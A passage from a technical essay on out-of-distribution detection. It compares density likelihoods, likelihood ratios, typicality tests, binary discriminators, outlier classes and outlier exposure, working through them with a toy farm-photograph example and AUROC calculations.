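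Two other common types of model showed the same pattern, and it persisted throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the house numbers sit "inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but a smaller variance, like the narrow normal distribution discussed earlier. If they are right, the models were not malfunctioning, and it was a mistake to expect a density to detect outliers of this kind.

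### Likelihood ratios

The best-known fix replaced the density with a ratio. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains a second generative model, the background model, on copies of the ordinary images in which each pixel has a fixed, independent chance of being replaced with a random value. The score is the likelihood under the first model divided by the likelihood under the second.

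The reasoning is that an image has a background and some content, and that the background dominates the likelihood. If the two are independent, p_in(x) = p_in · p_in(content). Suppose also that the damage destroys the content and leaves the statistics of the background roughly intact. The background factors then nearly cancel:

p_in(x) / p_damaged(x) ≈ p_in(content) / p_damaged(content)

This works without separating the background from the content. Zhang and Wischik doubt that anyone could learn that separation in practice.

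Another repair adds the image's compressed length in bits, L(x), as a measure of complexity, giving the score log₂ p_in(x) + L(x). Simple images have high likelihoods but short compressed lengths, so the two terms offset each other. This score is also a density ratio, with p_out(x) proportional to 2^(−L(x)), which assumes that outliers tend to be simple. With Glow's figures above, CIFAR-10 would score higher on average than the house numbers only if the house numbers compressed to files at least 3,300 bits shorter on average.

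Zhang and Wischik show that these and several other methods all divide p_in by a stand-in for p_out, and that even a score based on a classifier's label probabilities implies such a stand-in. On their account, the ratio is the correct score, and plain density is the special case where the stand-in is constant. Many of the original papers instead presented their ratio as a fix for a defect in generative models.

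But a ratio is only as good as its stand-in for the real outliers. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that detectors trained with perturbed images as outliers fail on certain outlier datasets. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, likelihoods, likelihood ratios and the corresponding binary discriminators all did poorly compared with methods that also use labels. Zhang and Wischik consider it an open question which stand-ins work for outliers that don't resemble them. They guess that collections of real images work better than damaged images because the real images overlap more with the outliers used in tests.

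### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

Another group of methods keeps the single density model and changes the rule for flagging inputs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) starts from the thin shell, the fact that samples from a high-dimensional distribution nearly always have a log-likelihood close to the average. The detector should therefore flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as unusually low. This test succeeded in many of the cases where plain likelihood had failed, but its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same observation about typical and high-density regions and proposes a different test.

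Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find the preference for typical inputs arbitrary. Consider 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Typical sequences have about 75 heads, and the typicality test flags the sequence of 100 heads. Yet that sequence is 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence in the accepted set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, which is better if the goal is a small set containing nearly all the probability.

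I think this shows that p_in alone can't justify a typicality test. Someone who expects outliers to be unusually simple images has a good reason to flag very high likelihoods, but that reason is an assumption about p_out, and the test fails when the assumption is wrong. For example, the test also can't detect the sign-flipped pairs, because their densities have the same distribution as those of ordinary pairs.

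### Is the model at fault?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also dispute the explanation that house numbers lie within the CIFAR-10 distribution. They argue that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs would not produce a house number even in infinitely many samples. If so, the true p_in is zero on every house number, and the exact density separates the two datasets perfectly. The error would then come from models that assign house numbers a high density when it should be zero.

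A model can make this error and still be nearly perfect by the usual measures. Suppose p_in is uniform over a million images, and there are 10,000 outliers that it never produces. A model that moves 1% of the probability evenly from the ordinary images to the outliers gives each ordinary image a probability of 0.99 in a million and each outlier one in a million, so every outlier is more probable than every ordinary image. Yet the average log-likelihood of ordinary images falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough.

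Some experiments support this view. *Understanding Failures* reports that the generative model PixelCNN++, trained on images of clothing in the usual way, had an AUROC of 0.097 against handwritten digits. When training also lowered the likelihood of digits, the AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. So the architecture could represent a good detector, but ordinary training didn't produce one. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* likewise finds that models like Glow learn local correlations between pixels that are not specific to the training images.

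Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the true distributions never overlap. Adding any amount of Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere, and intuition about high-dimensional densities has been wrong before. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath admit that their assumption is untestable, but they answer the argument about coordinates well. An input with zero density keeps zero density under any invertible transformation, so no change of coordinates can give it a higher density than the ordinary data.

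The two sides are closer than they appear, because assuming that outliers never fall where p_in is positive restricts p_out. The exact density is an optimal score under that restriction, but another score may do better without it. *Understanding Failures* demonstrates this by treating a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so that its density is known exactly. With photographs of celebrities as the outliers, the exact density had an AUROC of 0.96. A second model, trained briefly on samples from the first, fit those samples worse but had an AUROC of 0.98.

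The restriction also helps little with a model that can't represent exact zeros. Its errors will put some density outside the ordinary data, and where that density does harm depends on which outliers the model encounters. The experiment that fixed PixelCNN++ used handwritten digits as the outliers in both training and testing, so it supplied p_out directly.

### Weighing several kinds of outlier

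A practitioner who cannot name a single p_out may still be able to list candidates and weight them. An outlier drawn from the weighted mixture comes from each candidate with probability equal to its weight, so a score's AUROC against the mixture is the weighted average of its AUROCs against the candidates. The score with the highest average is therefore p_in(x) divided by the density of the mixture.

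In the farm example, an equal mixture of the original outliers and outliers spread evenly over the four types has probabilities 0.15, 0.135, 0.29 and 0.425 for A, B, C and D. The best order for this mixture is A, B, C, D. Its average AUROC is 0.793, compared with 0.771 for the order that was best for the original outliers alone.

The same calculation applies to benchmarks that report a mean AUROC over several outlier datasets. The density ratio for an equal mixture of those datasets achieves the highest possible mean, so the benchmark's designers choose a p_out when they choose the test sets.

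### Choosing a representation

Since density is optimal for uniform outliers, another option is to look for coordinates in which the outliers are roughly uniform. Järve and colleagues suspected that likelihoods fail because they are computed on pixels. They removed the final layer from pretrained classifiers, fitted a diffusion model (a generative model that learns to remove noise) to the remaining internal features, and used it to compute the likelihood of each image's features.

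The likelihood worked well on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 93.3% against house numbers, the outliers on which the pixel models had failed. It averaged 87.3% on outliers similar to CIFAR-10 and 91.7% on very different ones, while the best of six established methods reached 90.6% and 93.5%. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, however, the likelihood averaged 52.2% on similar outliers, barely better than guessing, while the six established methods scored between 78.7% and 83.7%. A simple normal distribution fitted to the same features scored 70.9%. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. The simpler model's higher score fits that explanation, but the experiment can't rule out that the features are less suited to density-based scores on this dataset.

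They hypothesise that some transformation always makes the outliers uniform, and leave the question to future work. Such a transformation does exist for well-behaved densities. Le Lan and Dinh describe a standard construction that turns a distribution with positive density on a convex region into a uniform one. If we apply it to p_out, then p_out equals 1 in the new coordinates, so the density of the ordinary data equals the density ratio. But we need to know p_out to build the transformation. In the brightness example, if the outliers have density 3x², they are uniform in the coordinate x³, where p_in becomes 2/(3x), the ratio of 2x to 3x². If the outliers are already uniform in x, the right coordinate is x itself, which gives the opposite ranking.

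## Binary discriminators and the extra outlier class

With a sample of outliers, the simplest way to learn the density ratio is to train a binary discriminator. Its output, d(x), estimates the probability that x is ordinary.

### The logistic discriminator

The usual loss for a discriminator is logistic loss, the binary form of cross-entropy. It equals −log d(x) when x is ordinary and −log(1 − d(x)) when x is an outlier. With weight λ on the outlier part, the quantity to minimise at each x is

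−p_in(x) log d(x) − λ p_out(x) log(1 − d(x))

This is a convex function of d(x). Setting its derivative to zero gives p_in(x) / d(x) = λ p_out(x) / (1 − d(x)), and solving for d(x) gives

d(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

This is the posterior q(x) for a stream in which the odds of an outlier, p(out)/p(in), equal λ. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that λ is typically 1 in training, so inliers and outliers have equal shares. The examples below also use λ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

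Like other classifiers, the network first computes a logit, v(x), and then sets d(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v(x))). At the optimum,

v(x) = log r(x) − log λ

so the logit is the log density ratio plus a constant. In the farm example, a clear picture (type A) has d = 0.909 and v = 2.30, which is log 10. Where r(x) is infinite, no finite logit is optimal, and the loss keeps falling as the logit grows.

Training only brings a network's loss close to the minimum, so we also need to know how far off d(x) can be when the loss is slightly above it. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the average error is at most the square root of half the excess loss. A discriminator whose loss is 0.02 above the minimum is therefore off by at most 0.1 on average, over an equal mixture of ordinary inputs and training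 outliers. The error in the density ratio can be much larger. Raising d by 0.1 changes the ratio from 1 to 1.5 if d starts at 0.5, but from about 8 to 99 if d starts at 0.89.

### Other binary losses

Logistic loss is one of many losses that would work. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, consider "strictly proper composite" losses, which are those whose only population optimum is Ψ(q(x)) for some fixed invertible function Ψ, called the link. With the usual convention that higher outputs mean "ordinary", Ψ is strictly increasing, so the optimal output is ranking equivalent to q and r.

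For example, least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) has a loss of −v on ordinary inputs and v²/2 on outliers. The expression −p_in(x) v + p_out(x) v²/2 is smallest at v = r(x), so the optimal output is the density ratio itself. The table gives the optimal output for LSIF and three losses from ordinary classification. Exponential loss, which the AdaBoost algorithm uses, is exp(−v) on ordinary inputs and exp(v) on outliers. Squared loss is (1 − v)² on ordinary inputs and (1 + v)² on outliers.

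| Input | Logistic, log r | Exponential, ½ log r | Squared, 2q − 1 | LSIF, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 2.30 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 10 |
| B (ordinary but ambiguous) | 2.71 | 1.35 | 0.88 | 15 |
| C (outlier resembling a known class) | −0.79 | −0.39 | −0.38 | 0.45 |
| D (plain outlier) | −2.48 | −1.24 | −0.85 | 0.08 |

Every column has the order B, A, C, D. The hinge loss of support vector machines is max(0, 1 − v) on ordinary inputs and max(0, 1 + v) on outliers. This loss is not strictly proper. The optimal v is +1 wherever q is above one half and −1 wherever q is below it, so A and B tie, C and D tie, and the AUROC falls from 0.904 to 0.865.

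Menon and Ong were mainly interested in density-ratio estimation, where the values matter as well as the order. One use is to reweight training data so that they resemble a different population. They prove that the excess loss is half the average, over outliers, of a "Bregman divergence" between the true ratio r and the estimate r̂:

φ(r) − φ(r̂) − φ′(r̂)(r − r̂)

Here φ is a strictly convex function that depends on the loss. The divergence is the gap at r between φ and its tangent line at r̂, so it is zero only when the estimate is exact. For LSIF, it is half the squared error.

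The losses differ in which errors they penalise most. Menon and Ong express this as a weight on each value ρ of the ratio, which applies when ρ lies between the estimate and the true ratio. The weight is constant for LSIF and 1 / [ρ(1 + ρ)] for logistic loss. Logistic loss therefore weights errors around a ratio of 0.1 a thousand times as heavily as errors around 10. Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, designed losses that instead favour accuracy at large ratios. In one of his examples, the model can only fit curves of the form kx² + d with k and d positive. Minimising different losses gives different curves even with unlimited data, because no curve of this form matches the true ratio.

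This matters less for detection, because all of Zellinger's curves rank inputs by their distance from zero and so give the same AUROC. In general, though, a restricted model can also rank inputs differently under different losses. Logistic loss at least emphasizes low ratios, where a detector that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs usually has its threshold.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the pairs of generative models in earlier likelihood-ratio methods with a logistic discriminator. The training outliers were either a large collection of web images or cropped and enlarged copies of the ordinary images. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and scene photographs as the test outliers, the AUROC was 97.3% after training on the web images and 37.0% after training on the crops. Both discriminators estimated a density ratio,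 but with different distributions in the denominator.

They also added the same small random noise to both datasets, which keeps the ratio finite. Adding noise to the outliers alone would have let the network separate the datasets by their noise level.

### An extra class for outliers

A discriminator can't say which animal is in a picture. The background-class method handles both tasks with a single classifier, trained with cross-entropy on all K+1 labels. Write p_k for p(k | x, in) and g_k for the predicted probability of label k. The quantity to minimise at x is

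−p_in(x) Σ_k p_k log g_k − λ p_out(x) log g_{K+1}

where the sum runs over the K ordinary labels. Dividing by p_in(x) + λ p_out(x) doesn't move the minimum, and it turns the expression into

−Σ_k q(x) p_k log g_k − (1 − q(x)) log g_{K+1}

The K+1 weights are non-negative and sum to one, so this is an ordinary cross-entropy with those weights as the target distribution. Its minimum is at the target:

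- label k gets q(x) p(k | x, in), for each k from 1 to K;
- label K+1 gets 1 − q(x).

Two scores follow naturally from these probabilities. The discriminator score, s1, is one minus the probability of the outlier class, and the product score, s2, is the largest probability among the ordinary labels:

s1(x) = 1 − g_{K+1}(x) = q(x)

s2(x) = max over k ≤ K of g_k(x) = q(x) m(x)

According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, Thulasidasan and colleagues used s1, as did *Informative Outlier Matters* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021). The product score is the maximum softmax probability over all classes except the outlier class. It equals the probability that x is ordinary and its most likely label is correct, which makes it relevant to combined rejection.

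| Input | Outlier class | s1 | m | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.95 | 0.864 |
| B (ordinary but ambiguous) | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.25 | 0.234 |
| C (outlier resembling a known class) | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.90 | 0.281 |
| D (plain outlier) | 0.923 | 0.077 | 0.40 | 0.031 |

The product score orders the types A, C, B, D and has an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.904 for s1. Nearly all of the difference comes from ranking C above B. The network gives B only a 6% probability of being an outlier, but it divides the rest equally among four animals, so each gets only about 24%. But at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, both scores accept A, B and C and reject D, so both have an FPR of 40%.

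Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that s2 is high only if x looks ordinary and the classifier is confident about its label. They argue that this makes s2 less dependent on the choice of training outliers. If the training outliers match those at test time, s1 is optimal and the label confidence in s2 only introduces a bias.

Changing the share of outliers in training, through λ, preserves the order of s1 but can reorder s2, because s2 multiplies q(x) by a quantity that doesn't depend on λ. If outliers make up 1% of the weighted training data, q is close to 1 for all four types, and s2 ranks them A, C, D, B, as m does, with an AUROC of 0.624. If outliers make up two thirds, the order is A, B, C, D and the AUROC is 0.899. The definition of s2 therefore has to include the value of λ.

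There is a third way to use the same network. Narasimhan and colleagues include a baseline that flags x when the outlier logit exceeds the largest ordinary logit by some margin. The difference between the largest ordinary logit and the outlier logit is

log [q(x) m(x) / (1 − q(x))] = log r(x) + log m(x) − log λ

This ranks inputs by r(x) m(x), whatever the value of λ. In the farm example the order is A, B, C, D, which differs from both the s1 order and the s2 order. With a margin of zero, the rule flags an input when "outlier" is the most likely label. An input with q = 0.6 and four equally likely animals has a probability of 0.15 for each animal and 0.4 for the outlier class, so the rule flags it even though it is probably ordinary.

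### A classifier and a discriminator in one network

Bitterwolf and colleagues also propose a network with K+1 outputs that keeps the two tasks apart. The first K logits go through a softmax and form an ordinary classifier, with probabilities h_k(x). The last logit goes through a sigmoid and forms a discriminator, d(x). The training loss is the sum of the classifier's cross-entropy on labelled data and the discriminator's logistic loss on both datasets. Each output appears in only one of these terms, so each has its own optimum:

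h_k(x) = p(k | x, in) and d(x) = q(x)

The discriminator's output d(x) and the classifier's label probabilities h_k(x) determine the background-class probabilities, which are d(x) h_k(x) for the ordinary labels and 1 − d(x) for the outlier class. Conversely, s1 of a background-class network is d(x), and dividing its ordinary-label probabilities by s1 gives h_k(x). We can therefore compute s1, s2 or any other combination of q and the label probabilities from either design.

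Their losses are also closely related. For an ordinary input with label k, the background-class loss is

−log [d(x) h_k(x)] = −log d(x) − log h_k(x)

which is the discriminator's loss plus the classifier's loss. For an outlier, both designs have the loss −log(1 − d(x)). If every ordinary input has a label and the weights match, the two losses are identical as functions of d and h. For a clear picture with the correct label, at the optimum, the loss is 0.147 in either design, made up of 0.095 for recognising that the picture is ordinary and 0.051 for the label.

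What differs is how the logits produce d(x). In a background-class network, the discriminator's logit is

log Σ_k exp f_k(x) − f_{K+1}(x)

where the sum is over ordinary labels. Raising the logit for "dog" therefore also makes the input look more ordinary, unless the outlier logit rises to compensate. The joint design has a separate logit for the discriminator, so its two tasks interact only through the layers they share. Sharing those layers does seem to help, since Bitterwolf and colleagues got worse detection from two entirely separate networks.

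The joint design can also use unlabelled ordinary images, each of which adds −log d(x) to the discriminator's loss and nothing to the classifier's. The standard background-class loss requires a label for every ordinary image, although one could add −log(1 − g_{K+1}(x)) for unlabelled ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the joint design worked better than outlier exposure when only 10% of the ordinary images had labels.

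### When the outlier sample contains ordinary data

So far the outlier sample has contained only outliers. But web images collected as outliers for an animal classifier will include some cats and dogs, and a sample recorded during deployment will contain mostly ordinary inputs if outliers are rare. Suppose that a share c of the sample is really ordinary. The discriminator then compares p_in with the mixture

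p_mix(x) = c p_in(x) + (1 − c) p_out(x)

and at the optimum, with λ = 1, its logit satisfies

exp(−v(x)) = p_mix(x) / p_in(x) = c + (1 − c) / r(x)

For any c below 1, the right-hand side falls as r(x) rises, so the logit still ranks inputs as r does, and the contamination does not lower an ideal discriminator's AUROC. In their class-ratio experiments, Zhang and colleagues deliberately added the ordinary images to the outlier sample so that the denominator of the ratio would cover every ordinary input.

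The values do change. Since exp(−v) can't fall below c, the discriminator never estimates a ratio above 1/c, and its output never exceeds 1 / (1 + c). With c = 0.2:

| Input | True r | exp(−v) | Estimated ratio | Discriminator output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 10 | 0.280 | 3.57 | 0.781 |
| B (ordinary but ambiguous) | 15 | 0.253 | 3.95 | 0.798 |
| C (outlier resembling a known class) | 0.455 | 1.960 | 0.51 | 0.338 |
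| D (plain outlier) | 0.083 | 9.800 | 0.10 | 0.093 |

A and B are now much closer together, so a network trained on finite data would be more likely to order them incorrectly. The product score s2 is less robust than s1 even at the optimum. At c = 0.2 it still gives the order A, C, B, D, but at c = 0.95 the discriminator outputs are so similar that s2 ranks D above B and reproduces the order of m.

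The distorted values also matter when we set a threshold from the costs of errors, or weigh the density ratio against the risk of a wrong label. Narasimhan and colleagues give a correction, which solves the equation above for r:

r(x) = (1 − c) / [exp(−v(x)) − c]

For B this gives 0.8 / (0.2533 − 0.2), which is 15, as it should be. But c is normally unknown. Their Algorithm 1 estimates it by averaging exp(−v(x)) over a set of strictly ordinary inputs, meaning inputs where p_out(x) = 0. At these inputs 1/r(x) is zero, so exp(−v(x)) equals c exactly.

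They suggest forming this set from prototypical training images or simply from a random subset of ordinary data, and in their experiments they used a random subset. A random subset satisfies the condition only if outliers never occur where ordinary inputs do. In general, the average of p_mix(x) / p_in(x) over random ordinary inputs is

c + (1 − c) × (the share of outliers that fall where p_in is positive)

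If the two distributions cover the same inputs, this equals 1 whatever c is. In the farm example, weighting the four values of exp(−v) by p_in gives 0.140 + 0.076 + 0.294 + 0.490 = 1. The algorithm would therefore estimate that the outlier sample contains no outliers, and the correction would set every ratio to zero. Type D makes up only 5% of ordinary inputs but contributes nearly half of the total, so a small subset would also give an erratic estimate.

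Prototypical images give a better estimate of c, but the resulting ranking can still be wrong. Using only clear pictures, type A, gives an estimate of 0.28. That is fairly close to 0.2, but it exceeds exp(−v) for B, so the corrected ratio for B is negative. A detector that ranked inputs by this ratio would put B, the most ordinary type, last.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, estimate the contamination without a separate clean set. They replace the sigmoid with a "corrected sigmoid", which has an extra parameter a that the network learns together with its other weights:

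d(x) = 1 / [1 + |a| + exp(u(x))]

Here u(x) is a linear function of the network's features. If the two samples are the same size, the correct value of a is c, and exp(u(x)) equals (1 − c) / r(x). An ordinary sigmoid can approach 1, but the true probability can't exceed 1 / (1 + c), or 0.833 when c = 0.2. A flexible enough network could learn this limit by itself, but a linear function of fixed features generally can't. Franc and colleagues prove that their form is exact when the features of both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, because log r is then linear in the features. With ImageNet as the ordinary data, the change improved their combined-rejection rule on all five outlier datasets, though the estimated ratio used alone did slightly worse on the same measure.

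To identify c, this method also has to assume that the outlier distribution is not itself a mixture of p_in and something else. The farm outliers violate this assumption. Their probability is at least one fifteenth of p_in for every type, so we can describe them as one part ordinary data and fourteen parts some other distribution that never produces type B. The contaminated sample could therefore be 20% ordinary pictures mixed with the original outliers, or 25.3% ordinary pictures mixed with this other distribution. Both descriptions give the same p_mix, so we can't determine c from p_in and p_mix, however much data we have.

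## Training for equal label probabilities on outliers

Outlier exposure trains the K label probabilities of an ordinary classifier to be equal on outliers, so that a low maximum softmax probability can indicate an outlier. Unlike a discriminator or a background class, it doesn't give the network an extra output for outliers.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) introduced the loss in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* and called it the confidence loss. Detectors of the time applied a threshold to the softmax probabilities of a finished classifier, and Lee and colleagues pointed out that this fails if the classifier is as confident on outliers as on ordinary inputs. Since nobody can collect every kind of outlier, they generated theirs with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from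 real ones. They modified the adversarial network to produce images at the edge of the ordinary data. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the loss but used large collections of real data as outliers. The loss is still the usual choice, according to *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

### The loss and its optimum

An ordinary input with label y has the usual cross-entropy loss, −log g_y(x). An outlier has the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution:

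−(1/K) Σ_k log g_k(x)

With four labels, this term is 1.39 if the network gives each label a probability of 0.25, and 3.46 if it gives one label 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Lee and colleagues wrote the term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which is the same expression minus the constant log K, so the same probabilities minimize both.

With p_k again short for p(k | x, in) and λ for the outlier weight, the quantity to minimise at x is

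−p_in(x) Σ_k p_k log g_k − λ p_out(x) Σ_k (1/K) log g_k

Both sums contain the same K logarithms, so we can collect the terms. Dividing by p_in(x) + λ p_out(x) gives

−Σ_k [q(x) p_k + (1 − q(x))/K] log g_k

As with the background class, this is a cross-entropy, and its minimum is at the target, which here is the brackets:

g_k(x) = q(x) p(k | x, in) + (1 − q(x))/K

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers. An ordinary classifier would learn the same result if someone gave every outlier a random label and added it to the training set, because a random label has the same expected loss as the uniform target.

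The largest of these probabilities is the uniform-label score:

s3(x) = q(x) m(x) + (1 − q(x))/K = 1/K + q(x) [m(x) − 1/K]

The second form shows that s3 ranks inputs by the product of two factors, the posterior q and the amount by which the label confidence exceeds 1/K. For the farm photographs, with λ = 1:

| Input | q | m − 1/K | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 0.909 | 0.70 | 0.886 |
| B (ordinary but ambiguous) | 0.938 | 0 | 0.250 |
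| C (outlier resembling a known class) | 0.313 | 0.65 | 0.453 |
| D (plain outlier) | 0.077 | 0.15 | 0.262 |

The order is A, C, D, B and the AUROC is 0.624. An ordinary classifier trained without outliers gives the same order, so perfect training with exactly the right outliers has not improved the ranking. It lowered the score of C from 0.90 to 0.453, but that of A only from 0.95 to 0.886. B has the lowest possible score under either method, and outlier data cannot raise it.

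The farm example is deliberately harsh, with 30% of its ordinary inputs completely ambiguous. If m were the same for every input and above 1/K, s3 would be ranking equivalent to q and therefore optimal. On some benchmarks, m is close to constant. Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with outlier exposure, labelled 95% of test images correctly. No classifier's expected accuracy can exceed the average of m, so that average must be about 0.95 or more on CIFAR-10.

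Outlier exposure needn't harm classification. Adding (1 − q)/K to every label's probability doesn't change which label is most probable, so the ideal network predicts the same labels as an ordinary classifier wherever q is positive. In Lee and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.2% on house numbers and from 80.1% to 80.6% on CIFAR-10, although they had worried that the extra term would reduce it.

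### The weight on outliers

The weight λ affects the optimum only through q(x) = r(x) / [r(x) + λ]. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, choosing values that barely affected accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues used outlier batches twice as large as the ordinary ones, but they averaged the loss over each batch, so the larger batches made training less noisy without changing λ.

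As λ approaches zero, q approaches 1 wherever p_in is positive, and s3 ranks inputs by m. When λ is very large, q is close to r/λ, and s3 ranks inputs by r(x) [m(x) − 1/K]. Changing λ can therefore reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose there are four labels, one input has r = 10 and m = 0.5, and another has r = 1 and m = 0.95. The second input scores higher than the first when λ is below 2.5 and lower when λ is above 2.5.

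The order of the farms doesn't depend on λ. A has a higher q and m than C, which has a higher q and m than D. B comes last because its second factor is zero.

### Inputs unlike either dataset

As with the other losses, q refers to the training outliers, and the choice of those outliers can matter a lot. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the detector flagged 99.8% of house numbers, up from 13.7%, but only 10.5% of scene photographs, down from 14.0%. When they instead trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs as the outliers, it flagged 100% of the scenes, up from 46.3%, presumably because varied photographs represent other photographs better than house numbers do.

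The loss doesn't constrain the output in regions where p_in and p_out are both zero. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) investigated what networks do there in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their ordinary inputs were points in two clusters in a plane, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They placed the training outliers close around the clusters and spread the test outliers over a square running from −50 to 50 on both axes. A network trained with the confidence loss was highly confident on many of the distant test outliers, while a network with an outlier class flagged them. Both methods worked when the training outliers covered the whole square.

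The networks used rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, so their logits are linear functions of the input far enough out in any direction. Along a ray from the origin, the logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds all the others by an arbitrary amount, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Low confidence far away would require two or more logits to tie for the largest slope, and training does not enforce this. With an outlier class, high confidence far away is harmless if the outlier logit has the largest slope. Vernekar and colleagues found that this tended to happen but could not guarantee it.

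In earlier work by Lee and colleagues, however, a similar network trained on outliers from a square running from −20 to 20 had low confidence everywhere outside the clusters, out to ±50. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues' outliers filled the smaller square, while those of Vernekar and colleagues lay close to the clusters. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about rays doesn't carry over directly to images, since pixel values are bounded. They also say that their analysis favours neither loss when the training outliers are a large natural dataset.

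### Coins and poker chips

Even where training outliers are plentiful, the K outputs omit some information. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same for every country. Suppose the data contain 20 equally common countries, and half of the coin photographs show the national side and half show the common side. The outliers in both training and testing are poker chips that nobody could mistake for coins.

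A photograph of the national side identifies the country with certainty, so m = 1. If the photograph shows the common side, it gives no information about the country, and every label has probability 1/20. All coins have q = 1 and all chips have q = 0.

| Photograph | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National side | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Poker chip | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

(The appendix that contains this example at one point prints both the in-distribution probability and s3 of a chip as 1. The correct values are 0 and 1/K.)

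The discriminator score s1 and the product score s2 both separate coins from chips perfectly. With s3, half of the coins score higher than every chip and the other half tie with every chip, so the AUROC is 0.75. To accept 95% of coins, the detector has to accept the tied coins and therefore every chip, so its FPR is 100%.

Longer training or a larger network wouldn't help. In the training data, photographs of the common side come with each of the 20 labels equally often, so their average loss is −(1/20) Σ_k log g_k(x), the same as the loss for a poker chip. Bitterwolf and colleagues observe that the problem exists even before the network is near the optimum if every country has the same set of common-side photographs and each training step uses the whole dataset.

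### Reading the outputs differently

For the coins, this can't be fixed by computing a different score from the same K probabilities, such as their entropy or their distance from uniform. The common side and the chip have identical outputs, so any function of the outputs gives them the same score.

Counting the unknowns shows why. The label probabilities contain K − 1 free numbers, since they sum to one, and q is one more. The network's output has only K − 1 free numbers, so many combinations of q and label probabilities produce the same output. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

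p(k | x, in) = 1/K + [g_k(x) − 1/K] / q(x)

This can't be negative, so q(x) must be at least 1 − K g_k(x) for every label k. A confident output therefore means that x is probably ordinary. For type A, s3 alone implies that q is at least 0.848. But if the output is uniform, the bound is zero, and q could be anything.

A different score can still help with milder ambiguity. One measure of distance from uniform adds up the amounts by which label probabilities exceed 1/K. At the optimum it equals

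q(x) Σ_k max(0, p(k | x, in) − 1/K)

Suppose a classifier has 100 labels. One photograph has q = 0.9 and is equally likely to show an oak or a maple. A second image has q = 0.5, and its label would be certain if it were ordinary. The maximum softmax probability is 0.451 for the first and 0.505 for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order. The distance from uniform is 0.882 for the first and 0.495 for the second, both close to the true q. Entropy also ranks the two images correctly. Splitting the probability between two labels out of 100 greatly reduces the largest probability but leaves the distribution far from uniform.

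There is some evidence of a benefit in practice. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied several scores to networks trained with outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. On outliers very different from the ordinary images, the average AUROC was 81.4% for the maximum softmax probability and 84.0% for GEN, a score based on a generalised entropy. On outliers similar to the ordinary images, the two were nearly equal, at 88.3% and 88.5%.

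Entropy and distance both still rank type B last, because its output is exactly uniform. D scores only slightly better. If the probability not assigned to its most likely animal is split evenly among the others, its entropy is 1.3859, compared with 1.3863 for B, and a network trained on finite data could easily rank the two in either order. A score could in principle rank exactly uniform outputs first, but in most applications it would then accept the most obvious outliers, those with q = 0.

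Using more than the softmax probabilities avoids the limit. Shen and colleagues fit one low-dimensional subspace to the network's internal features for ordinary images and another to its features for training outliers. They score an input by how much better the first subspace reconstructs its features than the second does. The logits also contain a number that the softmax probabilities don't, because adding the same constant to all K logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The outlier-exposure loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine that constant.

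### Other targets for outliers

Nothing in the derivation requires the outlier target to be uniform. If the target gives label k the probability t(k), the optimum is

g_k(x) = q(x) p(k | x, in) + (1 − q(x)) t(k)

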